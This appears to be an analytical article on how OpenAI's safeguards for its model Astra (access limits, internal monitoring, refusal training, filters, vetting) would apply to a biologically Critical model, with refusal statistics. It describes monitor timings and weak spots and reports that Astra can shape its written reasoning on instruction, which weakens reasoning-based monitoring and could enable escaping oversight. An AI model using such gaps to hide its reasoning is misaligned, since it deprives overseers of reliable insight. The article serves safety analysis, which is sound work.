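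OpenAI organised Astra's cyber safeguards around two dangers: a malicious person using the model, and the model causing harm without authorisation. Both are possible in biology, but some of the protections would be much less useful there.

| Safeguard for Astra | Value for a model that was Critical in biology |
|---|---|
| Encrypting the model and limiting who can use it | High, since theft or misuse by an employee would be just as dangerous |
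| Isolating research systems from the internet | Partial. It could stop a model contacting suppliers or remote laboratories, but not stop a person reading its answers |
| Monitoring the model's work with tools inside OpenAI | Partial, since the current system mainly detects unauthorised access, data theft and destructive actions |
| Testing for harmful behaviour before wider internal use | Useful if the model might act on its own, but not against a malicious user |
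| Training the model to refuse, and filtering its answers | The methods carry over, but biology needs its own rules and training |
| Giving defenders early access | Limited, because medical defences take much longer to develop and distribute than software fixes |
| Reporting flaws so that others can fix them | No close equivalent |

The internal monitoring system would need changes for biology. It examines the model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This system could probably detect a model that started ordering biological materials without permission. It might miss an employee's request for help with a dangerous design, because the model would be doing what the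 user wanted.

Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning is also becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about what to include in its written reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute did not test whether Astra could use this ability to escape monitoring.

OpenAI's filters for released models already use the same two-stage design in both areas, with separate rules for each. Better training against jailbreaks also helped in both. On a set of difficult prompts requesting severe biological harm, Astra refused 98.2%, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had chosen prompts that defeated its earlier models, which exaggerates the improvement, but Astra's own score is encouraging. SecureBio's results on a different set of requests were less favorable. The safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of those that SecureBio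 thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Some of the answers Astra did give may have been harmless, since SecureBio had noted that Sol's answers to such requests varied widely in risk.

That kind of success rate may be adequate at the High level, because OpenAI expects a novice to need repeated help. OpenAI says it is therefore less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of protection. An expert might need only one good idea or working design and could do the rest without the model. One failure of the safeguards might then be enough, and banning the account afterwards would achieve nothing.

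OpenAI could respond by limiting fuller biological answers to very few people, as it did with Astra's advanced cyber functions. That would protect against most outsiders. But the approved users would mostly be experts, as they are for GPT-Rosalind-6, so vetting would have to identify bad intentions in highly qualified people.

If these protections failed, there would be fewer other defenses than in cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledges in the framework that society has few safeguards against a novel pathogen of this severity. Apart from the halt rule, the framework's only specific guideline for a Critical model in biology is to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. That work takes years, so starting it only after a model had reached the threshold would do little good.
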